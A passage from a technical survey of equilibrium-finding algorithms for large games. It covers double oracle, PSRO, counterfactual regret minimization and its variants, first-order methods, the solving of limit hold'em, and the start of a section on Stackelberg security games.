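| 4 | Top (1/4), Bottom (3/4) | Left (1/2), Right (1/2) | Top or Bottom, 1.5 | Left or Right, 1.5 |

In round 4, no response outside the restricted game improves on 1.5, so the method stops with the equilibrium of the full game. Row 4 and Column 4 never entered the restricted game. Row 3 entered but has probability zero in the final strategy.

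### Why the answer is exact, and how large the error is before then

When the restricted game already contains both players' best responses to its equilibrium, those responses do no better than the equilibrium strategies, because no strategy in the restricted game does. Neither player can then gain by deviating in the full game. The method always reaches this point, because each earlier round adds at least one new strategy and there are finitely many, though the restricted game may first grow into the full game.

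Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. In round 3, the row player's best response to the column player's strategy earns 1.75, so the value is at most 1.75. The column player's best response to the row player's strategy holds the row player to 0.75, so the value is at least 0.75. The gap between the bounds is 1. The true value is 1.5, so the row player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.75 and the column player's has an exploitability of 0.25.

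The two exploitabilities add up to the gap. The gap is also the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, so a gap of at most ε means the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. A solver can therefore stop at any chosen accuracy without knowing the game's value.

The same idea works for more players and for infinite strategy sets. The method in Votroubek's *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games* (2026) stops when no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are closed and bounded, this happens after finitely many rounds for every positive ε. With ε = 0, the method may run forever. Its successive strategies may then fail to converge, but some subsequence of them converges to an equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, each round also has to find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which may be hard.

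### Column generation and generated cuts

Double oracle does column generation and constraint generation at once. Adding a row to the restricted game adds a variable to the row player's linear program. This is called column generation because each variable is a column in the program's table of coefficients. Adding a column to the restricted game adds an inequality to the same program, which is constraint generation.

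McMahan and colleagues also describe a single oracle version, which lists all of one player's strategies in advance and generates only the other's. They derived it from Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting up large linear programs. A simplex solver finds the optimum under the inequalities generated so far. The oracle then checks whether this point satisfies all the others and, if not, returns a violated one.

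The ellipsoid method could use the same oracle, but it would query the center of its ellipsoid, where any cut removes a guaranteed share of the volume. A solver that adds strategies as needed queries the optimum under the current inequalities. That point lies at the edge of the region they allow, where a new cut may remove very little volume, so the volume argument gives no bound on the number of rounds. However, this solver keeps every cut exactly instead of summarizing them all in one ellipsoid, and it can stop as soon as it has the few cuts that determine the optimum.

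Double oracle also avoids the nested runs of the ellipsoid-based Blotto algorithm. Any mixture of the allocations it has generated is a valid mixed strategy, so it doesn't need a membership test or have to decompose its final solution into pure strategies.

### Stopping Ellipsoid Against Hope early

Ellipsoid Against Hope, the method for correlated equilibria, already collects strategies in a similar way. In the version by Jiang and Leyton-Brown, each oracle call returns one outcome of the game. When the ellipsoid is small enough, the method solves the obedience inequalities with only the probabilities of the collected outcomes as variables. Any solution is an exact correlated equilibrium of the whole game, since the inequalities cover every possible deviation and the remaining outcomes have probability zero.

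This argument does not depend on the ellipsoid's final volume, so a program can try the last step after every few cuts and stop the first time it succeeds. If an attempt fails, the ellipsoid method continues as before, so the polynomial bound still holds.

The algorithm can also run without ellipsoids. If no mixture of the outcomes collected so far is an equilibrium, linear programming duality provides switching weights that give the players a positive total weighted gain from switching at every collected outcome. Given these weights, the oracle returns an outcome where the total gain is zero or negative, so this outcome must be new. The algorithm is then a form of column generation that takes its weights from the restricted program instead of an ellipsoid's center.

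In the game of chicken, suppose the program has collected only the outcome "both stop". Each driver would gain 1 by going, so putting a weight of 1/2 on each driver's switch from "stop" to "go" gives a total gain of 1. With these weights, both drivers go in the Hart–Schmeidler distribution. The oracle then fixes one driver's action at a time. If driver 1 stops while driver 2 goes, switching would lower driver 1's payoff by a weighted 1/2, so the oracle can choose "1 stops, 2 goes". This outcome is an equilibrium, and the program stops after one oracle call. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's worst-case formula gives a bound of about 16 million cuts for the same game.

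Without the ellipsoid method, the algorithm is only guaranteed to end once it has collected enough outcomes, and there may be exponentially many of them. Jiang and Leyton-Brown also suggest choosing outcomes with a high total payoff when several could serve as cuts. This may lead to a better equilibrium, although finding the best one is NP-hard in many of these games.

### Worst cases

Double oracle can add every strategy even when the equilibrium uses only one. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if the number is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name n − 1.

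If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2, while any larger number wins only 1. In the next round both name 1, and the best response is 2. With a thousand numbers, the method goes through all of them one at a time. Until the last round, each player could gain 2 by deviating, so stopping early does not help.

The number of strategies can be exponential in the size of the game's description. If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time and without seeing each other's digits, 20 digits give about a million numbers, but the rules need only a few states per digit. The largest number in play rises by at most one per round, so the method needs about 350,000 rounds on average from random starting numbers.

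In another of their examples, one player chooses a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. Choosing each bit by a fair coin toss is optimal and, like every equilibrium, gives positive probability to all 2ᵏ strings. Double oracle lists pure strategies one by one, so it needs exponentially many rounds to find an exact equilibrium. An approximate one takes far fewer, because after 2t rounds the strategies form a 1/t-equilibrium. For an error of 0.01, 200 rounds are enough, however long the string is.

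For zero-sum game trees without hidden information, Zhang and Sandholm's exponential lower bound on the number of rounds requires that the method always break ties in the worst way, both between equilibria of the restricted game and between best responses. Their proof fails if the method adds only responses that improve a player's payoff by a minimum amount. They leave open whether this rule would guarantee polynomially many rounds.

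Other researchers have changed the method to guarantee that it finishes in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree. Branislav Bošanský and colleagues published a sequence-form double oracle with this guarantee in 2014, and Stephen McAleer and colleagues published an extensive-form version in 2021. Both add parts of a plan, such as single actions, to the restricted game, so it does not need a separate entry for every complete plan. A player in the card game from the first section has 67 million complete plans but only 52 sequences of actions, and this smaller number limits how often the restricted game can grow.

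Double oracle's speed in practice is usually explained by the fact that many large games have equilibria with small support, meaning that they use few pure strategies. In a Blotto game with 30 troops and 20 battlefields, for example, some optimal strategy uses at most 621 of the 1.9 × 10¹³ allocations. The best responses must also lead to the right strategies quickly, and the number-naming game shows that small support does not guarantee this.

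*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes comparing many candidate strategies before adding any. For games constructed for its proof, the bound on the expected number of rounds approaches 2 + 2S as the number of candidates grows, where S is the size of the equilibrium's support. If the equilibrium uses a single pure strategy, this limit is four rounds.

### Experiments with exact best responses

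McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with a linear program for the entire robot problem. That program is compact, with one inequality for each combination of a grid cell and one of 16 directions of movement, or almost a million for the largest grid. These are five of their seven test problems, solved on a 1 GHz computer:

| Grid | Sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
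|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 57 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 seconds | 18.3 seconds | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 seconds | 15 |

The largest speed differences arose partly because the linear programming solver ran low on memory, and the times for double oracle exclude the overhead of calling that solver. On the two smallest problems, where memory was sufficient, double oracle was still 12 and 30 times as fast. Each round adds at most one path and one sensor placement, so 30 rounds produce only about 30 of each. Finding shortest paths took at least 90% of the time.

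Manish Jain and colleagues applied double oracle to security games on graphs in 2011. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, used it on real road networks. One player, Blue, drives from one place to another, and the other, Red, has a limited budget for attacking road segments. Blue's loss grows with travel time and with every attacked segment on the route. Blue's best response is therefore a shortest path, while Red solves a knapsack problem to choose the most valuable set of segments within the budget.

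Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium of this game is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. The ellipsoid method therefore has no polynomial guarantee here either, so double oracle's lack of one is no disadvantage. On a map of eastern Ukraine with 5,730 nodes and 18,110 road segments, they stopped when the gap fell to 0.1. Blue loses 1 for an attack on an ordinary segment and 3 for an attack on a bridge. As Red's budget grew from 1 to 6, the number of rounds rose from 19 to 49 and the running time from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. A Southern California network with 56,410 nodes took longer. Overall, they report times of seconds to a few minutes.

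With one variable per road segment, the ellipsoid method would need at most about nine billion cuts for the Ukrainian map if R/r is 10⁶. That limit is guaranteed for all problems of that size, while the 49 rounds were measured on one map.

Strategy generation also works when marginals do not determine the payoffs. In *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2024) study conflicts that a player wins, regardless of margin, by taking either more battlefields than the opponent or more than half of all battlefields. They prove that finding a best response to a given mixed strategy is NP-hard in both versions.

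If each player has 25 units for 20 battlefields, there are about 1.4 trillion allocations. All battlefields have the same value, so a player loses nothing by choosing a set of unit counts and assigning them to the battlefields in random order. This leaves 1,946 strategies per player, such as "four units on one battlefield, three on another and one on each of the rest". But each payoff is now an average over all possible orderings. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński compute it in polynomial time with a dynamic program, but filling in the full payoff table is still the slowest part of solving the game.

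Double oracle needs only part of the table. For 25 units and 20 battlefields, it was 34 times as fast as computing the whole table in the first version and 10 times as fast in the second. A player never needs to send a battlefield more than one unit above the largest number the opponent ever sends there, and a rule based on this fact raised the factors to more than 300 and more than 80. These figures understate the advantage, because they leave out the time the standard method would then spend on the linear program.

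These experiments show that double oracle can solve particular large games quickly, and faster than solving the whole game at once. They don't show how much faster it would be than the ellipsoid method on the same games, because none of them timed the ellipsoid method.

### Learned best responses

In games such as StarCraft, even one best response is too hard to compute exactly. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO) for such games in 2017. PSRO keeps the structure of double oracle but trains each new response by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Researchers have used variants of it for StarCraft and Barrage Stratego. According to Zhang and Sandholm, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games with far too many states to list.

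The measured gap no longer bounds the error, because a learned response may earn less than the true best response. The measured gap is then too small. If each player's learned response falls short by at most 0.1, the true gap is at most 0.2 larger than the measured one, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee any such limit on the shortfall.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls its result an empirical equilibrium. Its algorithm stops when a new strategy no longer lowers the value of the restricted game by more than a set threshold. This rule can stop too soon, as in the number-naming game, where the value of the restricted game is zero in every round although each player could gain 2 until the end. The capture-the-flag game has one special case where a best response is certain. A defense that allows no captures must be a best response,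 because the number of captures cannot fall below zero.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) models the attacker with a diffusion model. Its algorithm reaches a 4ε-equilibrium with a probability that the user can set. In practice, the number of rounds is capped to limit running time, so a run may end before the guarantee applies.

Other work speeds up solving the restricted game. Online double oracle (Le Cong Dinh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the linear program with multiplicative weights, which shift probability towards strategies that have done well. It resets all weights to be equal whenever a new strategy is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. Computing this weight takes only the new strategy's payoff against the opponent's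 average strategy so far. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one has weight 3, this method plays the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, while a reset would give each 1/3.

In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the strategies found by virtual double oracle contained an almost exact equilibrium after about 20 best-response computations, compared with about 55 for the version that resets the weights. But in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, and in a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, virtual double oracle was more exploitable than the version with resets when Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions in each response with random ones to imitate imperfect learning. The best results came from a version that gives much less weight to the past, but Wang and colleagues chose its setting for each game after seeing the results.

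## Iterative solvers for large zero-sum games

Double oracle works well when an equilibrium uses few strategies. But a good poker strategy has to specify what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, so poker solvers usually work on the whole game tree. Exact linear programming runs out of memory on the largest trees, so solvers for these games start from arbitrary strategies, improve them step by step and stop when the error is small enough.

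### Linear programming on game trees

Kuhn poker, which has three cards and 12 information sets, is small enough to solve from a full payoff table. Leduc poker has six cards and 288 information sets, but more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. The sequence form avoids the payoff table, and simplex or interior-point solvers can handle the resulting linear program. In 2003 Darse Billings and colleagues used the sequence form on simplified versions of Texas hold'em to build the first competitive poker program. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, a game invented for research, which has 3.94 million information sets after symmetries are removed. It is the largest game solved with a sequence-form linear program in the history that Bowling and colleagues give.

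Memory limits linear programming because the linear program has to list the payoff matrix. Suppose each player holds one of 1,000 possible hands when the players compare cards after the betting. Each player's strategy needs 1,000 weights for this ending, but the matrix needs a payoff for up to a million pairs of hands. An iterative solver can instead compute each payoff from the rules as needed. Bowling and colleagues estimate that efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, while the iterative method they used needs memory that grows linearly.

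Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, reduced this problem by factoring the payoff matrix A as Â + UVᵀ, where Â, U and V together have far fewer nonzero entries than A. The linear program then stores these three matrices instead of A, but needs some additional variables.

Poker matrices suit this method because the payoff at showdown depends mostly on which hand is stronger. Sorting the hands by strength therefore produces large triangles of equal numbers in the matrix. With 1,024 hands, such a triangle has about 525,000 entries. One column of U and one column of V, with 1,024 nonzero numbers between them, reproduce the 512-by-512 square inside the triangle. This leaves two triangles of 512 hands each, which can be split the same way. After ten rounds, about 11,000 numbers describe the whole triangle.

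With this change, simplex and interior-point solvers became competitive on poker endgames even with iterative solvers written specifically for poker. The simplex and interior-point solvers also return exact solutions.

### Regret matching

The most widely used iterative solvers for large games rely on regret minimization, in which each player plays repeatedly and shifts toward actions that would have done better. A player's regret for an action is the total extra payoff the player would have received by always playing that action. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, plays each action with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, the player may choose uniformly at random.

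If the column player chooses Left, they pay the row player 3 against Top and 1 against Bottom. If they choose Right, they pay 0 against Top and 2 against Bottom. When both players start with equal odds, the column player expects to pay 1.5. Left would have cost 2 and Right would have cost 1, so the regret is −0.5 for Left and 0.5 for Right, and the column player always chooses Right in round 2. Top and Bottom both earned 1.5 in round 1, so the row player has no regret and keeps equal odds in round 2. Against Right, however, Top earns 0 and Bottom earns 2, so the row player switches to Bottom in round 3.

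The strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling, but their averages approach an equilibrium. Over the three rounds, the row player chose Top with an average probability of 1/3 and the column player chose Left with an average probability of 1/6. The row player's best response to the column player's average earns 11/6, and the column player's best response holds the row player's average to 4/3, so the gap is 0.5. Adding the players' largest regrets, 1 and 0.5, and dividing by the three rounds gives the same number. This equality holds in every zero-sum game, so small average regret means a small gap.

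*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives the bound for regret matching. After T rounds with k actions whose payoffs differ by at most L, a player's regret is at most L√(kT), whatever the opponent does. The average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

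In a game tree, regret matching on complete plans would have to track one regret per plan, which comes to 67 million for the card game with 26 decisions per player. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this in 2007 with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at each information set. CFR weights each position by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to it, leaving out the probability of the player's own earlier choices.

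In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose player 1 has the queen and passes, and player 2 bets one chip. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Suppose player 2 currently bets always with the king and half the time with the jack. Each of the six deals has probability 1/6, so the position with the king has weight 1/6 and the one with the jack has weight 1/12. One update for player 1 then works as follows:

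1. Calling is worth −2 · 1/6 + 2 · 1/12 = −1/6.
2. Folding is worth −1 · (1/6 + 1/12) = −1/4.
3. If player 1 currently calls half the time, the current strategy is worth −5/24.
4. The regret for calling rises by 1/24, and the regret for folding falls by 1/24.

If both regrets started at zero, player 1 always calls in the next round. This gives player 2 a reason to bluff less. If player 2 bet with the jack only one time in three, calling and folding would be worth the same to player 1.

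CFR leaves out player 1's own probability of passing because a player who currently never passes would otherwise learn nothing about what to do after passing. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over all complete plans is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium. Each iteration goes down the tree to compute probabilities and back up to compute values. CFR stores only two numbers per action, a regret and a running total for the average strategy.

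### Faster variants

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, replaces regret matching with regret matching+, which resets every negative regret to zero. In the game with Left and Right, the players' strategies are the same under both rules for three rounds, but the column player's stored regrets are not:

| After round | Regret matching: Left, Right | Regret matching+: Left, Right |
|---|---|---|
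| 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |

In round 3 the row player switched to Bottom, which makes Left the better response. Under regret matching+, the column player plays Left with probability 2/3 in round 4. Under regret matching, Left's cumulative regret is still negative, so the column player chooses Right again.

CFR+ also updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously, goes through the whole game tree instead of a random sample, and weights round t in proportion to t in the average strategy. Tammelin and colleagues proved the same 1/ε² rate for CFR+ as for CFR. On Rhode Island hold'em, regret matching+ alone beat CFR, and weighting the average improved the result further.

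Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, shrinks old regrets by a factor in each round, so early mistakes matter less. Predictive CFR+, which Gabriele Farina and colleagues published in 2021, adds a guess of the next regrets before choosing a strategy. A natural guess is that the next round will repeat the last one. After round 3 in the table, this guess would raise the column player's regrets from 1 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.5, and the probability of Left from 2/3 to 4/5.

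Predictive CFR+ is the fastest variant on most benchmarks, but not on poker games, and it can be slow even on tiny games. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, discuss a game with three actions per player and payoff rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1), on which the gap appears to shrink only in proportion to 1/√T. The length of the regret vector acts like the inverse of a step size. In the predictive version this length can fall, and the player's strategy then changes abruptly, which makes the opponent's predictions inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by shifting the predicted regrets so that the length never falls. They proved that, for zero-sum games in table form, the gap of the average strategies then shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

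### Heads-up limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest poker game that people play competitively. The game has two players, fixed bet sizes and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after symmetries are removed. The largest simplified version solved before then had 3.8 × 10¹⁰.

Storing the regrets and the strategy at four bytes each would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the values to integers and compressed them, which brought the total on disk to 10.9 terabytes. They split the game into 110,565 subgames according to the public cards and bets, and spread these over 199 computers with 24 cores each. One more computer handled the start of the game. An iteration took 61 minutes, and 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days, or 900 core-years.

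The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's basic bet) per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish this strategy from a perfect one. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so the average over a lifetime is uncertain by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. At the 95% confidence level, the player could detect only an exploitability above about 1.05 thousandths. Bowling and colleagues also proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths per hand.

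The evidence for this result is an exact best-response computation, which a technique from 2011 had made feasible for a game of this size. The theorem about CFR+ could not have established the result, because its error bound after 1,579 iterations is more than a trillion times the largest difference between payoffs. The bound is so large because it adds up the regrets of all information sets. The best-response computation also allowed Bowling and colleagues to use the strategy of the last iteration, which had no convergence guarantee. They had computed the average strategy too, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

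### First-order methods

A first-order method uses only products of the payoff matrix with vectors. Several such methods have better proven rates than CFR.

The payoff that a row strategy guarantees is its minimum over all n columns, and the slope of this minimum jumps wherever the worst column changes. Yurii Nesterov replaced the minimum with a smooth function that differs from it by at most μ · ln n, where μ is a small number chosen in advance. Accelerated gradient methods optimize a smooth function to within ε in about √(S/ε) steps, where S bounds how quickly the slope changes. For an error of ε, μ must be about ε/ln n, which makes S about (ln n)/ε and the total about √(ln n)/ε steps. Nesterov's excessive gap technique smooths both players' problems and reduces the smoothing as it proceeds.

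Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox method of 2004 reaches the same rate by computing a trial step before each actual step. In the simplest case, one player chooses a number x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it, with an equilibrium at x = y = 0. From (1, 0), an ordinary gradient step of size 1/2 leads to (1, 0.5), which is 12% farther from the equilibrium, and later steps spiral outwards. A method with trial steps uses the slopes at (1, 0.5) to step from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5) instead. Each such step brings the players 10% closer to the equilibrium. Mirror-prox adapts this idea to probabilities.

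The primal–dual hybrid gradient method halves the number of matrix products. One player moves, and the other responds to an extrapolation of that move. In the same example, the distance shrinks by about 13% per step in the long run. Google researchers built the linear programming solver PDLP on this method, and Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang wrote a version for graphics processors (GPUs), cuPDLP. GPUs suit first-order methods because thousands of processor cores can share a matrix–vector product. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) mention GPU versions of the excessive gap technique for poker, which split the work only at the root of each player's decision tree. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR itself as matrix operations that go through the tree one level at a time, so that a GPU can process all the nodes of a level together.

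On the example with x and y, looking ahead reduces the distance to 10⁻³ in 67 steps and to 10⁻⁹ in 200. The number of steps grows with log(1/ε), as it does for the ellipsoid method. Some first-order methods have this rate on every matrix game, but with a factor that depends on the game. Gilpin and colleagues proved such a bound in 2012, which *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) gives as a constant times κ · ln(1/ε). Here κ compares the size of the payoffs with a measure of how well-conditioned the matrix is, and nobody knows it before solving the game. For an error of 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 2,000 iterations times the constant if κ is 100, and about two billion times the constant if κ is 10⁸.

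The corrected predictive method of Zhang and colleagues also converged at this fast rate in experiments. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, gave a proof of why this happens for zero-sum games in table form. The length of the regret vector grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles. Near a unique equilibrium, the set of actions in use then stays fixed, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the final step size is small enough. They ran the method on 216 random games and could determine the limit precisely in 184, all of which met this condition. The measured rate matched the predicted one almost exactly. The theorem applies only near the equilibrium, so it does not bound the time needed to get there.

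### Comparing the methods at two accuracies

The table compares the proven rates for a zero-sum game with 1,000 strategies per player. The rows for iterative methods leave out constants and logarithms. The ellipsoid row uses the bound 2n(n + 1) · ln(R/r). The set of strategies within ε of the optimum contains a copy of the feasible set scaled by about ε. The largest ball that fits inside the set of probability vectors with 1,000 entries has a radius of about 1/1,000, so R/r is about 1,000/ε.

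| Method | Iterations for error 10⁻³ | Iterations for error 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 1/ε² (CFR, CFR+) | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| Rate 1/ε (excessive gap, mirror-prox) | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Ellipsoid bound | 28 million | 55 million |

The ellipsoid bound only doubles between the two columns. It falls below 1/ε when the error is smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

In a game of this size, an iterative solver takes about four million operations per iteration to multiply the payoff matrix by one vector and its transpose by another. An ellipsoid step takes about the same number, half to update its own matrix and half to find a violated constraint. At ten billion operations per second, reaching an error of 10⁻³ takes 0.4 seconds with a solver that converges at the rate 1/ε and up to three hours with the ellipsoid method. For an error of 10⁻⁹, the times are 4.6 days and six hours.

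Methods whose running time grows with log(1/ε) are therefore better for high accuracy, but the ellipsoid method is not the fastest of these. The standard bound for interior-point methods is about √n · ln(1/ε) iterations, which is about 650 here. Each iteration solves a system of 1,000 equations, which takes a few billion operations, so the run takes a few minutes at most.

The ellipsoid method and CFR both have trouble with large game trees, but the ellipsoid method needs far more memory. With a million realization weights, its matrix alone takes eight terabytes, whereas CFR's memory use grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. In *GPU-CFR*, Li and Huang (2026) measured about 570 bytes per node for their implementation, or 0.6 gigabytes for a million nodes. On trees of this size, a logarithmic dependence on accuracy helps only if the solver can also exploit sparsity, as interior-point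 solvers do with factored payoff matrices.

### How many matrix–vector products are necessary

Researchers also study how many matrix-vector products any method needs. In this model, an algorithm learns about the payoff matrix only through queries. In each query, it submits a mixed strategy for each player and receives the expected payoff of every action against those strategies. For about twenty years, the best known number of queries for an error of ε was about 1/ε. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) lowered it to about ε^(−8/9), ignoring logarithmic factors, in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*. That is about 460 queries instead of 1,000 for an error of 10⁻³, and 100 million instead of a billion for 10⁻⁹. They did not study running time, and the omitted logarithmic factors could cancel the gain at low accuracy.

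Kornowski and Shamir (2024) proved in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* that every deterministic algorithm needs at least about ε^(−2/5) queries on some games. This is about 16 queries for ε = 10^(−3) and 4,000 for ε = 10^(−9), which leaves a large gap between this lower bound and the best known upper bound.

These bounds concern games too large to read in full. In a game with 1,000 strategies per player, 1,000 queries with pure strategies reveal the whole matrix, and an algorithm could then solve the game with no further queries. Reducing the number of queries needed for an error of 10⁻⁹ therefore helps only if each player has far more than 1,000 strategies.

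### Solver comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared discounted CFR, predictive CFR+, their corrected version of predictive CFR+ and an adaptive form of gradient descent on six small games: Kuhn and Leduc poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel, Battleship and the three-by-three game above. No algorithm was best on all of them. Most of the others eventually overtook discounted CFR when the required error was very small. Discounted CFR kept a slight lead only on Leduc poker, in the comparison of average strategies.

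Adaptive gradient descent did about as well as the regret-based methods. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that regret matching is fast because its step size is well chosen and adjusts to the scale of the payoffs at each information set. This could explain why older first-order methods lagged behind CFR on large games despite their better convergence rates. Zhang and colleagues counted only matrix–vector products, not other computation. Their corrected method needs a more complicated computation at each information set, so each iteration is slower than in predictive CFR+.

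Other recent comparisons measure the time per iteration of CFR. Kim and Sandholm's GPU code was up to 3,413 times as fast as the C++ code in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms. Part of this speedup comes from the choice of baseline, since OpenSpiel's code favors readability over speed. According to Li and Huang, the same GPU code is still slower than a well-optimized CPU program.

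Their program, GPU-CFR, prepares the whole sequence of operations for a game in advance, because only the numbers change between iterations. On the same GPU, it was 30 to 80 times as fast as Kim and Sandholm's code across eight games. GPU-CFR was faster than that code even when GPU-CFR ran on eight CPU threads, so most of the gain comes from the preparation. On part of a no-limit hold'em game with 83,040 information sets, an iteration took 0.4 milliseconds, so 1,579 iterations would take less than a second.

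Faster iterations do not change the rate of convergence. If a method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach an error of ε, running it 80 times as fast makes the error about nine times smaller in the same time. If it needed only on the order of log(1/ε) iterations, the same speedup would multiply the number of correct digits by about 80, until rounding errors set a limit.

Fasoulakis and colleagues tested a method for games in table form that reduces the gap directly and solves a small linear program at each step. With thousands of strategies per player, it took about as long as optimistic gradient descent, a standard first-order method, and was often faster. None of these comparisons includes the ellipsoid method.

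### Where high accuracy matters

An error of 10⁻³ was small enough for hold'em because chance in the game makes smaller errors too hard to detect. Equilibrium refinements, which require sensible play even after mistakes, need much more accuracy because they usually rely on tiny minimum probabilities like those Miltersen and Sørensen use.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which a player chooses Out and receives 1, or chooses In and then either Good, which gives 1, or Bad, which gives 0. The plan "Out, and Bad if I ever choose In" is optimal, but it picks the worse action if the player chooses In by mistake. If the player must choose In with a probability of at least 0.001, planning Bad lowers the player's expected payoff by about 0.001, so a solver with an error of 10⁻³ may still return this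 plan. If three such mistakes must happen in a row before a decision matters, the loss falls to about 10⁻⁹.

The refinement is defined as a limit, so solving the game once with a very small forced probability is not enough for an exact answer. Ganzfried's algorithm finds a solution of the linear program that stays valid for all sufficiently small probabilities, then computes the limit of the player's behavior. In the example, the weights of "In" and "In, then Good" both go to zero, but their ratio goes to 1, so the player should choose Good. Ganzfried lists eight other refinements that polynomial-time algorithms can compute in zero-sum game trees.

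*Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) states that only linear programming could then find equilibria precise enough for such refinements, and that factored payoff matrices made linear programming practical for larger games. The fast convergence that Zhang and colleagues observed suggests that iterative methods may now reach that precision too, but their test games were small.

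### What poker benchmarks leave out

Poker has features that help iterative solvers. All bets are public, so Bowling and colleagues could divide hold'em into 110,565 subgames for separate computers. Games with hidden moves offer fewer such divisions. Limit hold'em also has at most three actions per decision. CFR stores a regret for every action, so it cannot directly solve a Blotto game in which a commander chooses among 1.9 × 10¹³ allocations in a single move. Such a game must first be represented more compactly, for example as a layered graph in which the commander sends troops to one battlefield at a time.

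Poker results can also mislead researchers about which algorithm is best, since discounted CFR tends to do well on poker and predictive CFR+ on most other games. Researchers have begun to use more kinds of games. Li and Huang's eight games include dice and board games, and *Solving Pasur Using GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) applies CFR to a different kind of card game. These games are much smaller than limit hold'em, which has 3 × 10¹⁷ states. At 570 bytes per node, 80 gigabytes of GPU memory would hold about 140 million nodes.

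Match results can't replace a measurement of exploitability, because a program that does better in matches can still lose more to a best-responding opponent. Hyperborean 2009, a poker program from the University of Alberta, lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the solved strategy, while its 2008 predecessor lost 22.5. Against a best-responding opponent, the 2009 program would have lost 441 thousandths per hand, compared with 267 for the 2008 program.

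## Stackelberg security games: algorithms and deployed schedulers

The iterative solvers for poker rely on the game being zero-sum. Airport police and a terrorist group may rank the same targets differently, so a police scheduler has to find a Stackelberg equilibrium instead. Since 2007, three American security forces have used software that does this. Most of its algorithms solve mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Solvers aren't guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, but standard ones handle many of these programs quickly.

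### Several types of attacker: DOBSS

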